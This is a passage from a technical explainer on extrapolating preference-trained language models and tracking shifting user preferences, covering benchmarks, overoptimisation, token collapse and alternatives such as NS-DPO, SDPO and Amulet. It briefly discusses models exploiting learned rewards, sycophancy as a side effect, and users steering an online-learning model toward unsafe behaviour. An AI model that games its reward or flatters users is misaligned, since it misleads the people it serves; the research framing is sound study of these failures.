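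These examples follow the paper's theorem, which fits a polynomial of order M to M + 1 labels. The paper also gives a difference equation that, taken literally, is one order lower. Under that equation, the first-order method would repeat the latest labels, as the lifelong baseline does, and the second-order method would extrapolate along a straight line. The theorem is more consistent with the paper's description of the baseline as the zero-order case.

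The researchers ran the benchmark on the 8-billion-parameter models. In this table, "continued" means that training started from the previous century's assistant, and "restarted" means that it began again from the original one:

| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continued | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 |
| Lifelong, restarted | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.84 | 31.34 |
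| First-order forecast, continued | 0.58 | 6.95 | 5.09 | 31.33 |
| First-order forecast, restarted | 6.24 | 6.78 | 27.16 | 31.00 |
| Second-order forecast, continued | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.07 | 30.07 |
| Second-order forecast, restarted | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.49 | 29.81 |

Continued DPO with no forecast scored best on both tasks. Adding a forecast to DPO lowered every score, and the second-order forecast lowered scores more than the first-order one, even on the task designed to reward foresight.

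With RLHF, forecasting helped when training restarted each century and hurt when it continued from one century to the next. The gains may have little to do with predicting preferences. Repeated RLHF sometimes damaged the assistant so badly that it could no longer answer the questionnaire, and the benchmark scores such rounds as zero. Restarted forecasting also raised the PG-Follow score, even though its target is the present century, so a correct forecast should not help. Qiu and colleagues attribute that result to the second-order method's stability and describe all their findings as exploratory.

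The table also lacks a model that never updates. On some dimensions, the historical models of different centuries are very similar, so a fixed model might score well too. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how much of a score like 7.03 out of 8 comes from following changes in values. The researchers acknowledge that their historical models capture past values only to a limited extent.

They also raise a limitation of extrapolation in general. It can strengthen or weaken moral ideas already in the data, but it can't easily produce new ones, which seem to have driven much of past moral progress.

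### When the model influences its users

A forecast can also change the preferences it is meant to predict. PG-Coevolve simulates this by fine-tuning, twice each century, the model that stands in for people, first on answers from the next century's historical model and then on the assistant's own answers. The benchmark compares the resulting values with those of the historical models. With DPO, the second-order forecast scored 38.96, the first-order forecast 36.54 and the lifelong baseline 36.65. With RLHF, the lifelong baseline scored 38.65, but neither forecasting method finished because both broke the assistant.

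The second-order forecast scores highest on this task, but it beats the best baseline by only 0.3 points, and the paper gives no error ranges for the scores. The simulation may also be less interactive than its name suggests. The paper describes influence in both directions, but in its pseudocode the assistant always learns from the original historical model, not from the simulated people it has influenced. Under that pseudocode, a mistaken forecast could change those people's values, but the assistant would never train on the changed values.

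Repeated extrapolation could itself change preferences if users get used to the model's answers. Suppose a user's preferred length has fallen from 180 words to 160 and would have stayed there. The developer forecasts 140 and shortens the model's answers to match, which moves the user's preference a fifth of the way towards 140, to 156. The next forecast extends this 4-word fall to 152. If the user keeps moving a fifth of the way towards each new forecast, their preference eventually settles at 155. If they move half of the way each time, it settles at 140. The developer would see preferences continuing to fall and might take this as evidence that the forecasts were right, although the forecasts had caused the further fall.

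Staying at 160 would have avoided this error, but following users closely has its own risks. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn the reinforced beliefs, which could reduce diversity and entrench false beliefs. It presents what it calls the first real-world evidence that such a loop reinforces users' beliefs. A developer could leave some users on an unextrapolated model and compare them with the rest, to separate changes the model caused from changes that users would have made anyway.

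### Later tests and individual users

Two years after ProgressGym appeared, the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) still uses it as an example of alignment that follows values over time. Other relevant tests use something easier to date than preferences. In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) train a search model to prefer documents from a particular period, then combine the weight changes for different periods. They report that extrapolating these changes helps the model with future dates. Their "preferences" are a way to match documents to dates, so the result doesn't show that people's preferences keep changing in the same direction.

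In earlier work on time vectors, Nylund and colleagues updated their models to later years and found that scaling up the original year's weight change also improved performance on many tasks. That change contains no information about later years, so a better score on future data needn't mean that a method has found the direction in which things are changing. A fair test of such forecasts should include this simpler extrapolation as a baseline.

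They also found that the weight changes for neighbouring years are more alike than those for distant years. This doesn't show that future changes can be forecast, because a random walk has the same property and its next step is unpredictable. Models trained on one month's news also did relatively well on news from the same month in other years. If preferences have a similar seasonal cycle, extrapolating the change from autumn to winter would move a model further from spring.

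The closest evidence about individuals comes from shopping. In *MEMOIR*, Bae (2026) built a recommender that summarises each customer's activity month by month. It computes the difference between the last two summaries, predicts the next one, and uses both to rank products. Part of its training encourages successive changes to point in the same direction. Bae tested it on Amazon reviews from 99,355 people.

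Removing the part of training that encourages steady directions barely changed the score for ranking quality, which went from 0.0643 to 0.0644, where 1 is perfect. Removing the monthly division lowered it only to 0.0633. These tests don't isolate the value of forecasting, because the recommender without the steady-direction term still used the latest change and the predicted summary. MEMOIR ranked products better than its strongest competitor for the customers whose behaviour changed most, but also for those whose behaviour changed least, and Bae leaves the reason open. Bae also warns that the assumption of a steady direction fails for people who alternate between summer and winter purchases, and may make recommendations worse for them.

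No published study appears to have tested whether extrapolating between a language model's checkpoints can anticipate one person's next preference.

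## What goes wrong when a model is pushed further along a preference direction?

Extrapolation can make a model worse even when users want more of what training gave them, because the preference direction includes everything that training changed, and a larger λ multiplies all of it. Some of the evidence comes from extrapolated models, but more comes from models trained too hard or with too weak a KL penalty. Theory suggests that extrapolated models should behave similarly, but this is an inference.

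### Length and format

Preference training rewards whatever the preferred answers have in common, including features unrelated to why people preferred them. Zheng and colleagues call these spurious features and warn that ExPO amplifies them along with the rest. They examine length most closely. As a model moves along the direction, its answers eventually stop getting better but can keep getting longer.

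In their early version, the highest reward scores usually came when answers averaged 500 to 600 tokens, although the preferred answers in the training data averaged only 319. These figures come from different sets of instructions, but they suggest that extrapolation made answers much longer than the ones annotators preferred. Their experiments with more data and higher learning rates showed that heavier training could make this worse.

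Comparing AlpacaEval's raw and length-controlled win rates gives a rough idea of how much response length contributed to ExPO's gains. Across the twelve public models in the early version, ExPO raised the raw win rate by an average of 4.4 points and the length-controlled rate by 2.1. For InternLM2 20B, the gains were 10.1 and 2.4 points. Among the models trained for the controlled experiments, length control removed almost two-thirds of the gain for the model trained on 40 per cent of the data, but only 15 per cent for the fully trained model. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of length for each checkpoint.

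Length control doesn't correct for other features of presentation. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that used a particular format, removed the format, and had several preference models choose between the two versions. They made 200 such pairs for each format. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. These are the percentages of pairs in which the version with the format won:

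| Format | GPT-4 Turbo | Zephyr 7B's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5 | 37.5 |
| Lists | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| Emojis | 86.8 | 26.5 |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| Links | 87.3 | 58.0 |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8 | 21.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is also AlpacaEval's judge, so a model can raise its win rate by using more bold text, even with length control.

The last column matters for extrapolation because DeRa multiplies this implicit reward by λ. According to the whole-response formula, raising λ would make the version with exclamation marks relatively more likely in 72 per cent of pairs, and the version with an affirmative tone relatively less likely in 79 per cent. A developer could run this test on any two checkpoints before extrapolating, because it requires only the probabilities that each model assigns to existing text.

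Zephyr's direction doesn't match most of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences, even though GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Zephyr. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback than in other datasets. They suggest this is because GPT-4 scored each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, instead of giving one overall judgement.

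A small amount of biased data can make a reward model favour particular formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed every response containing bold text or lists from a reward model's training data, then added back a few pairs in which the formatted response was always preferred. When these pairs made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 per cent, and its preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 per cent. Policies trained with DPO then picked up such biases. Repeated rounds of DPO, with the reward model scoring new answers each time, amplified the biases more than a single round on the same number of prompts. Extrapolating between rounds, as APO does, could plausibly amplify them further, but the experiment did not test this.

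Deleting all the formatted answers removed 57 per cent of the preference pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that splits its score into a quality score and a format score. Training penalises any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text from 89 to 50.5 per cent and for lists from 92.5 to 53 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Choosing α with such a reward model would at least avoid rewarding candidates for their formatting.

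### The effects of a weaker KL penalty

Extrapolation imitates training with a weaker KL penalty, so it may cause the problems that a weak penalty is known to cause. The main one is *overoptimisation*, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Raheja and Pochhi describe how true quality usually rises to a peak and then declines as a policy moves away from its reference model.

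*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to treating an estimated reward as if it were exact. Suppose two answers have almost the same estimated reward, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. The answer with the lower estimate is the safer choice, but both RLHF and DPO favour the one with the higher estimate.

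Extrapolation magnifies errors in the learned reward. If β = 0.1 and training has overestimated an answer's reward by 0.1, the error alone multiplies that answer's odds by 2.7 at λ = 1, by 7.4 at λ = 2 and by 20 at λ = 3. We can't tell from the two checkpoints which part of the log-ratio is error.

Barla and colleagues propose a remedy called PEPO, which trains several versions of a model on separate parts of the preference data. For each answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any version gives it and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one version gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The lowest values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the final probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A ends up well below the first version's 0.7 because the second version gives it only 0.1. The full method also adjusts each version's probabilities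 before comparing them. Barla and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. The same idea might help with extrapolation, since a direction that appears in every version is less likely to come from the quirks of one part of the data.

It is also hard to tell when a model has gone too far. Barla and colleagues argue that DPO loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable signal for stopping training because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of a model's answers. They state this as a premise, but *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) offers supporting evidence from 17 training runs of Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback. The better a run ranked held-out responses, the less often two outside reward models scored its answers above the original model's, with rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79. The runs used different training methods, so the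 correlations don't prove that better ranking caused worse answers. They do show that ranking accuracy can be a misleading way to choose between models, and the same could be true of choosing between values of α.

In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent measurement of how a weak penalty affects DPO. They trained OLMo 3 7B with seven values of β, which sets the penalty's strength, from 0.2 to 0.002, and averaged the model's scores on 11 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge. Standard DPO did best at about β = 0.02. Below that, its scores dropped sharply, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all its ability.

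For a model trained at β = 0.1, the optimal β of 0.02 corresponds to λ = 5. The values of α Zheng and colleagues tried on public models, from 0.1 to 0.5, correspond to β between 0.091 and 0.067, well above the drop. But λ = 5 isn't a safe limit for other models, because the correspondence between λ and β is only approximate in practice. The learning rate in this experiment was also five times the one Dutulescu and colleagues used for DPO in their main comparison, and a lower rate might have moved the drop to a lower β.

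Results from GAW-PO, the paper's own method, suggest that distance from the reference model isn't the only cause of the damage. A rejected answer to a maths problem may contain several correct steps and one mistake, but DPO makes every token in it less likely. GAW-PO penalises a token less if the penalty would interfere with learning the preferred answers. With this change, the model's average score was 47.8 at β = 0.002, compared with 39.9 before preference training. Giving every rejected token about half the usual penalty also prevented most of the damage, with an average score of 45.7. A preference direction with fewer penalties on correct steps might allow a larger λ, but this is a conjecture because the experiment trained a separate model at each β.

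Weakening the penalty can also suppress the preferences of a minority. The extreme case, with no penalty, is called *preference collapse*, but the loss begins well before that point. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A and 40 per cent prefer B, the reference model gives them equally often, and training at β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split. Extrapolating to λ = 2 gives A 69 per cent of the time, and λ = 5 raises this to 88 per cent. If the minority are the first to adopt a preference that others will share later, extrapolation makes the model less likely to give answers that the developer will soon need.

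### Collapse onto a single word

Training can also damage a model so badly that it repeats one word endlessly. *ECHO*, by Li and colleagues, traces this failure to a change inside the network that preference training barely limits.

Before choosing each token, a language model produces a list of numbers called a *hidden state*, which its output layer converts into a logit for every possible token. Preference training changes these hidden states. Li and colleagues split the change into an average part, which is nearly the same at every position and for every prompt, and a remainder that varies. They call the average part the *common-mode offset*.

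The offset affects preferred and rejected answers almost equally. In four runs that collapsed, it lowered the log-probability of both by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the difference between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average. The training loss depends on this difference, so the loss has little effect on how much the offset grows. The output layer turns the offset into a roughly constant bonus for certain tokens. When one token's bonus is larger than the lead of the word the model would otherwise have chosen, the model chooses that token at almost every position.

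In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to rank responses to driving situations. The model ranked the best response first in 99.5 per cent of held-out cases, but 96 per cent of the answers it wrote broke down, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they trained this way collapsed.

These runs used a ranking loss that keeps pushing preferred and rejected answers apart until the gap is very large. Standard DPO stops much sooner, and models trained with it did not collapse, even with three times as much training. SimPO, a popular alternative to DPO, lies between the two. Two base models collapsed when Li and colleagues used SimPO to train all their weights for three times the usual length.

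The *dose*, a token's bonus divided by the lead it has to overcome, measures how close a model is to collapse. In the runs that collapsed, a token took over most positions only after the median dose passed 1, though a dose above 1 didn't guarantee a takeover.

The dose gives a way to estimate where extrapolation becomes dangerous. Suppose the output layer itself hasn't changed. Mixing the logits as DeRa does then multiplies every change in the hidden states by λ, including the offset, so a dose of D becomes λD and reaches 1 at λ = 1/D. In this table, the first column of figures comes from Li and colleagues, and the second is calculated from it:

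| Training | Median dose at λ = 1 | λ at which the dose reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, usual length | 0.08 | 12.5 |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned model, three times as long | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| SimPO from a base model, usual length | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| SimPO from a base model, three times as long | 0.53 | 1.9 |

The last two rows are for SimPO runs that trained only small added matrices. All the doses are for the token that took over in an earlier UltraFeedback run, and a different token could reach the threshold sooner. The calculation also ignores the varying part of the change, which λ multiplies too. The limits are rough, but they suggest that the same λ could be harmless after one kind of preference training and ruin the model after another.

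Li and colleagues reversed the collapse without retraining. They calculated the offset's effect on the logits of the main Llama 2 model and subtracted half of that effect each time the model chose a token. On 60 held-out prompts, the share of answers that broke down fell from 100 per cent to zero. This correction halves only the shared part of what training changed, whereas DeRa at λ = 0.5 would halve all of it. For a model that has not yet collapsed, they recommend penalising the offset during training for its size and for how strongly it favours particular tokens.

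Removing the repetition doesn't guarantee good answers, because a model can degrade without repeating itself. When a base model was trained with SimPO for the usual length, the standard checks counted almost none of its answers as broken. But its text drifted into strings of unrelated words, and a reward model scored the original base model's answers higher on 93 per cent of prompts. Adding SimPO's offset to the base model didn't reproduce this problem, so subtracting the offset may not fix it.

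Starting from a fine-tuned model, as developers usually do, reduced the risk with SimPO but didn't remove it. After the usual amount of training, the reward model scored the new answers higher on 63 per cent of prompts. After three times as much training, it scored them higher on only 34 per cent, even though none of the answers counted as broken under the standard checks.

Image models provide a more direct test of extrapolation. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applied DeRa's mixture to Stable Diffusion XL, which turns random noise into a picture through a series of small steps. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixtures closely matched models retrained with other penalties. On a measure of how much people would like the pictures, the average error was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. In the published examples, the pictures improve as λ approaches 1. Further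 increases make them less attractive and add artefacts like those of a model that has learned to exploit its reward, although moderate values above 1 still have roughly the effect of a weaker penalty.

Manujith and colleagues also point out a mathematical problem that can arise above λ = 1. At each step, both models predict a Gaussian distribution for the next version of the picture, with variances σ₁² for the reference model and σ₂² for the preference-trained one. The variance of the mixture, σ², satisfies

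1/σ² = (1 − λ)/σ₁² + λ/σ₂²

If σ₁² = 1 and σ₂² = 2, the right-hand side is 1 − λ/2. It reaches zero at λ = 2, and beyond that the variance would have to be negative, so the mixture no longer exists. When the two variances are equal, the formula gives the same variance at every λ, so this problem can't occur. The pictures could still get worse, because the centre of the distribution keeps moving away from both models' predictions.

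Language models don't have this problem, because a mixture over a finite list of tokens always gives valid probabilities. A developer who sets λ far too high will therefore never see an error message, and the output may be either fluent-looking text or nonsense.

### Side effects that nobody measured

Extrapolation can also change qualities that were not used to choose α. Zheng and colleagues checked for this with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of mathematics, common sense, general knowledge and the tendency to repeat common falsehoods. In the early version of their paper, ExPO slightly raised the average score overall, but in the later version they found that it could increase the alignment tax. The average can also hide a drop on one test, since a model could become less truthful while improving enough at mathematics to make up for it.

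The control experiment in *GAW-PO* shows that such changes can affect some skills much more than others. Replacing the tailored penalties with uniform ones left most mathematics scores about the same but lowered the score on HumanEval+, a coding test, from 75.4 to 62.4 per cent. A developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the drop in coding performance.

Small side effects are easy to miss at λ = 1. Suppose preference training raised the share of answers containing an invented fact from 2 to 3 per cent. In a test with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval, that is about 24 answers instead of 16, which could easily be chance. If the log-odds keep changing at the same rate, the share reaches 4.5 per cent at λ = 2 and 6.6 per cent, or about 53 answers, at λ = 3. The developer needs to repeat the tests after extrapolating, because a side effect that looked like noise in the trained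 model may have become serious.

Existing safety measurements mostly cover qualities that researchers had deliberately trained. Liu's PEO experiments scored the harmfulness of models that had been extrapolated toward harmlessness. Liang and colleagues also counted refusals of harmless questions. ExPO's three main benchmarks don't test for refusals or sycophancy. A developer who extrapolates along a general preference direction therefore can't rely on those results to show that the model still refuses dangerous requests or hasn't started agreeing with whatever users say.

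The evidence on factual accuracy is also limited. The leaderboard's test of common falsehoods covers only part of accuracy, since a model can avoid well-known myths and still invent details about obscure subjects. In DeRa's student-debt example, the made-up point disappeared at a higher λ. This suggests that extrapolation doesn't always make invention worse, but one prompt isn't enough to show that it is safe.

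Sycophancy is a plausible side effect because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. If the preference data are even slightly biased towards such answers, the preference direction will probably include that bias. Developers could check for it by comparing the preference direction with a sycophancy direction built by contrastive weight steering, then asking the extrapolated model questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

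### Checks on an extrapolated model

The reward model used to choose α shouldn't also judge the final comparison, because choosing the α that scores highest inflates its score. Zheng and colleagues chose α with a reward model that hadn't been used to label the data or train the public models. This reduced the risk of exploiting a reward the models had already learned, but it didn't prevent the inflation. The final judges should preferably be people, since two automatic judges may share the same biases.

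The choice of judge can change the result considerably. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models with their less biased reward model instead of a standard one, one system based on GPT-4 Turbo rose four places and Llama 3 70B fell three. A developer who compares an extrapolated model with the original should therefore report the length-controlled win rate beside the raw one, and count the bold text, lists and links in both sets of answers. If the advantage disappears when both answers are in plain text and similar in length, extrapolation has mainly changed how the answers are presented.

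Some warning signs don't require a judge. Li and colleagues calculate the offset from the hidden states of two checkpoints, so a developer who has both can see which tokens the offset favours before extrapolating. In seven of the nine training runs they monitored, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight most favoured, in some cases 1,200 steps earlier. They also measured how unlikely each new model's answers were under the reference model. When they trained a fine-tuned model with SimPO for three times the usual length, this measure rose from 1.35 to 3.86 per token, but the repetition checks detected no problem.

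A developer can use these measurements to cap α, increasing it in small steps and stopping when the length-controlled win rate levels off, surprise rises sharply, or any safety or accuracy test gets worse. If several values perform about equally well, the smallest is best because it magnifies unmeasured side effects the least. A low cap also limits the overshoot if users' preferences have reversed since the last checkpoint.

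## How does extrapolation compare with further training and with steering during use?

A cap on λ limits the damage when users' preferences have reversed, but it doesn't help the model follow the new ones. Following them requires a new direction, which has to come from new information about users. A developer can either keep training the model on fresh feedback or leave the weights unchanged and steer each answer during use, based on what the user has written or chosen.

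### Discounting old preference pairs

Suppose a developer has collected preference pairs over several years. Standard DPO gives them all equal weight, so judgements that users would no longer make count as much as recent ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduced *non-stationary DPO* (NS-DPO), which multiplies the loss on each pair by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the time at which an annotator judged the pair, T is the present, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. γ was 0.95 on two of the paper's three language-model datasets, which halves a judgement's weight about every 14 time steps. The rest of the calculation is the same as in DPO, so training takes about as much compute.

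If annotators judge equally many pairs in each of 100 time steps and change their minds at step 81, the new judgements make up 20 per cent of the data. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, they receive 65 per cent of the weight. In theory, APO, which alternates DPO with extrapolation, gives the oldest rewards the most weight because of its momentum.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2 7B with three kinds of simulated drift:

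- In a set of survey questions about global issues, the labels moved gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- In UltraFeedback, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain date and from another afterwards.
- In a set of prompts about harmful requests, the labels moved from a helpfulness score to a safety score, either suddenly or gradually.

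After training, the model was tested on picking the preferred answer in held-out pairs labelled with the newest preference. On the survey questions, NS-DPO was right more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for methods that ignore dates. Writing the date into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO barely helped. With sudden changes, NS-DPO led by up to 20 points when the change came late and affected most of the pairs. When the preference never changed, NS-DPO did as well as DPO.

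The developer still has to choose γ. For the sudden changes from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues set it with a formula that includes the date of the change, which a developer usually wouldn't know. The exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in a small synthetic experiment stayed above 80 per cent for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Son and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the method can lose, for a simplified class of policies. The limit grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving it takes 16 times as many pairs.

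These experiments measure how well a model ranks existing answers, not how good the answers it writes are, and the ECHO experiments on UltraFeedback showed that the two can diverge. These experiments also test whether a model can catch up with a change, not whether it can anticipate one. In the survey data, opinions had stopped changing by the last third of the time steps, and the test used those final opinions.

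Discounting works badly for preferences that recur. If each time step is a week and the discount factor γ is 0.95, a judgement from a year ago has about 7 per cent of its original weight. A user whose preferences shift in the same way every winter would have to teach the model again each year.

### Keeping earlier preferences

Training on new feedback can also make a model forget preferences that have not changed. A model trained to write shorter summaries may lose some of the tact it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and two methods for learning preferences one task at a time are designed to limit it.

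COPR starts from the same formula for the best policy that DeRa uses. It estimates this policy for each task from a sample of responses. When training the model on a new task, COPR uses the best policies for earlier tasks as constraints and adjusts the strength of those constraints during training.

LifeAlign (2025) trains a model with an objective that focuses on the new preferences and is designed to protect what the model learned before. After each task, the method compresses what the model has just learned into fewer dimensions to filter out noise, then merges the result into a long-term memory.

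A constraint that protects old preferences could slow the model's adaptation when a user has abandoned one of them, because the same constraint that preserves the model's earlier tact would also preserve its earlier answer length. The developer has to decide which old preferences still hold.

A third method merges checkpoints to make repeated training steadier. In ordinary repeated DPO, the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next, so errors can build up. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) replaces that reference model with a weighted average of all the checkpoints so far. It learns the weights from preference pairs, with a term that discourages putting all the weight on one checkpoint.

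The weights can't be negative and have to add up to 1, so TPMM-DPO interpolates. If three checkpoints give answers of 200, 180 and 160 words, an equal average would give about 180, whereas extrapolating from the last two with α = 1 would give 140. Averaging is much less sensitive to noise. If each checkpoint has an independent error with variance ν², the average of three has an error variance of ν²/3, compared with 5ν² for the extrapolation. But the average lags behind if preferences are changing. The lag matters less in TPMM-DPO than it would in a finished model, because the average is only the reference model for the next round.

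Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on pairs that a reward model had labelled, after swapping the labels on a random share of them. GPT-4.1-nano then compared each model's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. These are the win rates, in per cent:

| Share of labels swapped | Ordinary DPO, round 2 | Ordinary DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
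| 0% | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 70% | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With 10 per cent of labels swapped, a simple average of the checkpoints reached 63.7 in the third round, so learning the weights produced more than half of the gain over ordinary DPO.

Fu and Xue swapped labels to imitate careless annotation, not a change in preference. But when they swapped 70 per cent, most of the labels favoured the worse answer, much as they would if users had reversed their preference. Ordinary DPO shifted further towards the worse answers, falling from 49.2 per cent after the first round to 42.8 after the third, while TPMM-DPO fell only to 46.4. The slower fall is an advantage if the labels are wrong, but it also means that the model takes longer to follow users who really have changed their minds.

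### Learning from what users write next

Collecting preference pairs takes effort, but users react to answers in ordinary conversation anyway. They ask for something shorter, point out a mistake or complain about the format. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn these reactions into a training signal. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), works as follows:

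1. The model answers a prompt, and the user replies.
2. The same model receives the original prompt again, now with the user's reply added as a hint.
3. For each token of the original answer, the method compares the probability with the hint to the probability without it.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the hint raised its probability and less likely if the hint lowered it.

The signal for each token is

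log[p(token with the user's reply)/p(token without it)]

Suppose a user asks for only YES or NO, the model writes a full sentence, and the user complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.4 to 0.1, that word gets a signal of −1.39. A word whose probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6 gets +0.41.

This log-ratio has the same form as the implicit reward that DeRa and ExOPD amplify. Those methods compare two checkpoints from a past training run, so the direction is fixed. SDPO compares the same model with and without the user's latest message, so each message can supply a new direction.

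Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets them, the average log-ratio for a whole answer equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. That term varies from answer to answer, so even under these assumptions the answer with the highest log-ratio needn't be the one the user likes best.

The first test of the method used about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection of chatbot logs in which users give some sign of what they think. Training raised Qwen3 8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and slightly improved its scores on tests of instruction following, reasoning, creative writing and knowledge. Qwen3 4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

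The gains came from the users' replies rather than from copying the logged answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, because supervised fine-tuning on those answers cut Qwen3 4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. But this experiment pooled many users and ignored dates, so it does not test whether a model can follow one person's preferences over time.

In one experiment with simulated users, Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3 4B summarise Reddit posts for a user who liked concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. Qwen3 8B played the user and judged the results. After 50 interactions, or about three updates of 16 interactions each, the judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. After 200 interactions, the figure was more than 95 per cent. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model when the original was given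 a full description of the user's tastes.

#### A reversed preference

In a second experiment, the simulated user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The published curve shows the model quickly unlearning the old style and settling on the new one.

Extrapolating from two checkpoints saved during the first 250 interactions would instead have made the answers even more concise and casual. SDPO needs no separate step to detect the change in preference, because the user's next complaint already reflects it. SDPO also doesn't train on stored feedback from earlier interactions, so the old preference remains only in the weights.

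The simulated user made this easier than a real one might, because the researchers instructed it to comment on every answer, mention only its own preferences, and use straightforward language. Real users often move on to another subject. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that in such cases the unrelated messages produce a signal close to zero. That protects the model from learning nonsense, but the model also learns very little from a user whose preferences have changed and who doesn't mention it, like the restaurant owner in HorizonBench.

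#### Three preferences in turn

In a third experiment, the researchers introduced three preferences to a single Qwen3 8B model, one after another, for 500 interactions each. The simulated user disliked emojis, filler such as "Good question", and long lists with heavy formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the user and the judge because smaller models were too unreliable for these profiles. For each preference, the researchers measured the model's win rate against the checkpoint saved when that preference was introduced.

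The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones over all 1,500 interactions. This shows that continued training needn't cause forgetting when preferences are compatible. But all three preferences favour plainer answers, so learning one may well have reinforced the others. A harder test would follow "no emojis" with an unrelated preference, such as one for more examples.

The judge compared only the style of the answers, not their correctness, so a model could have scored better while becoming less accurate. The experiments also don't include a user who returns to an old preference after reversing it. SDPO would presumably have to learn that preference again, whereas a developer who had kept the old checkpoint could restore it.

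Learning from every reply also creates a security risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could make a model unsafe by rewarding unsafe behaviour over many conversations, and that SDPO does not by itself distinguish such users from honest ones. Extrapolation is less exposed to this risk because users don't affect the direction after training. They could still affect the resulting model if the developer chose λ from their feedback.

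### Amplifying a stated preference

The simplest way to steer a model without training is to state the user's preference in a prompt, such as "be concise", but the effect is often too weak. *Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the effect of such a prompt as the model generates each token.

Amulet runs the same model twice per token, once with the user's stated preference in the prompt and once without. It starts from the probabilities computed with the preference and updates them repeatedly. Each update favours tokens that the preference has made more likely, and a penalty keeps the result near the starting point. The paper treats this as an *online learning* problem, in which a method improves a decision step by step as information arrives. It also gives a formula for each update, so the repetitions need no training and, the paper reports, add very little time.

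The formula shows that Amulet is itself a kind of extrapolation. Let D be the difference in log-probabilities between the prompted and unprompted versions of the model. Substituting Amulet's definitions into the update shows that every iteration gives the unprompted log-probabilities plus a multiple of D, up to a constant. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues chose, that multiple, m, follows the rule

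m₁ = 1, mₜ₊₁ = [20(m₁ + m₂ + … + mₜ) + 20t + mₜ]/(20t + 1)

The first four values of m are 1, 1.95, 2.46 and 2.80. It reaches about 4.5 after 20 iterations and about 5.9 after 80. m plays the same role as λ in DeRa, but it scales the effect of the prompt instead of the effect of training. In the earlier three-token example, a strength of 5 would give token A a probability of 0.80 and token C a probability of 0.004.

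In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, most runs did best with 40 to 80 iterations and got worse with more. They suspect that the method begins to overfit its rough estimate of what the user wants. Under the rule above, extra iterations keep raising m, which could explain the decline, since results also get worse when a developer sets λ too high.

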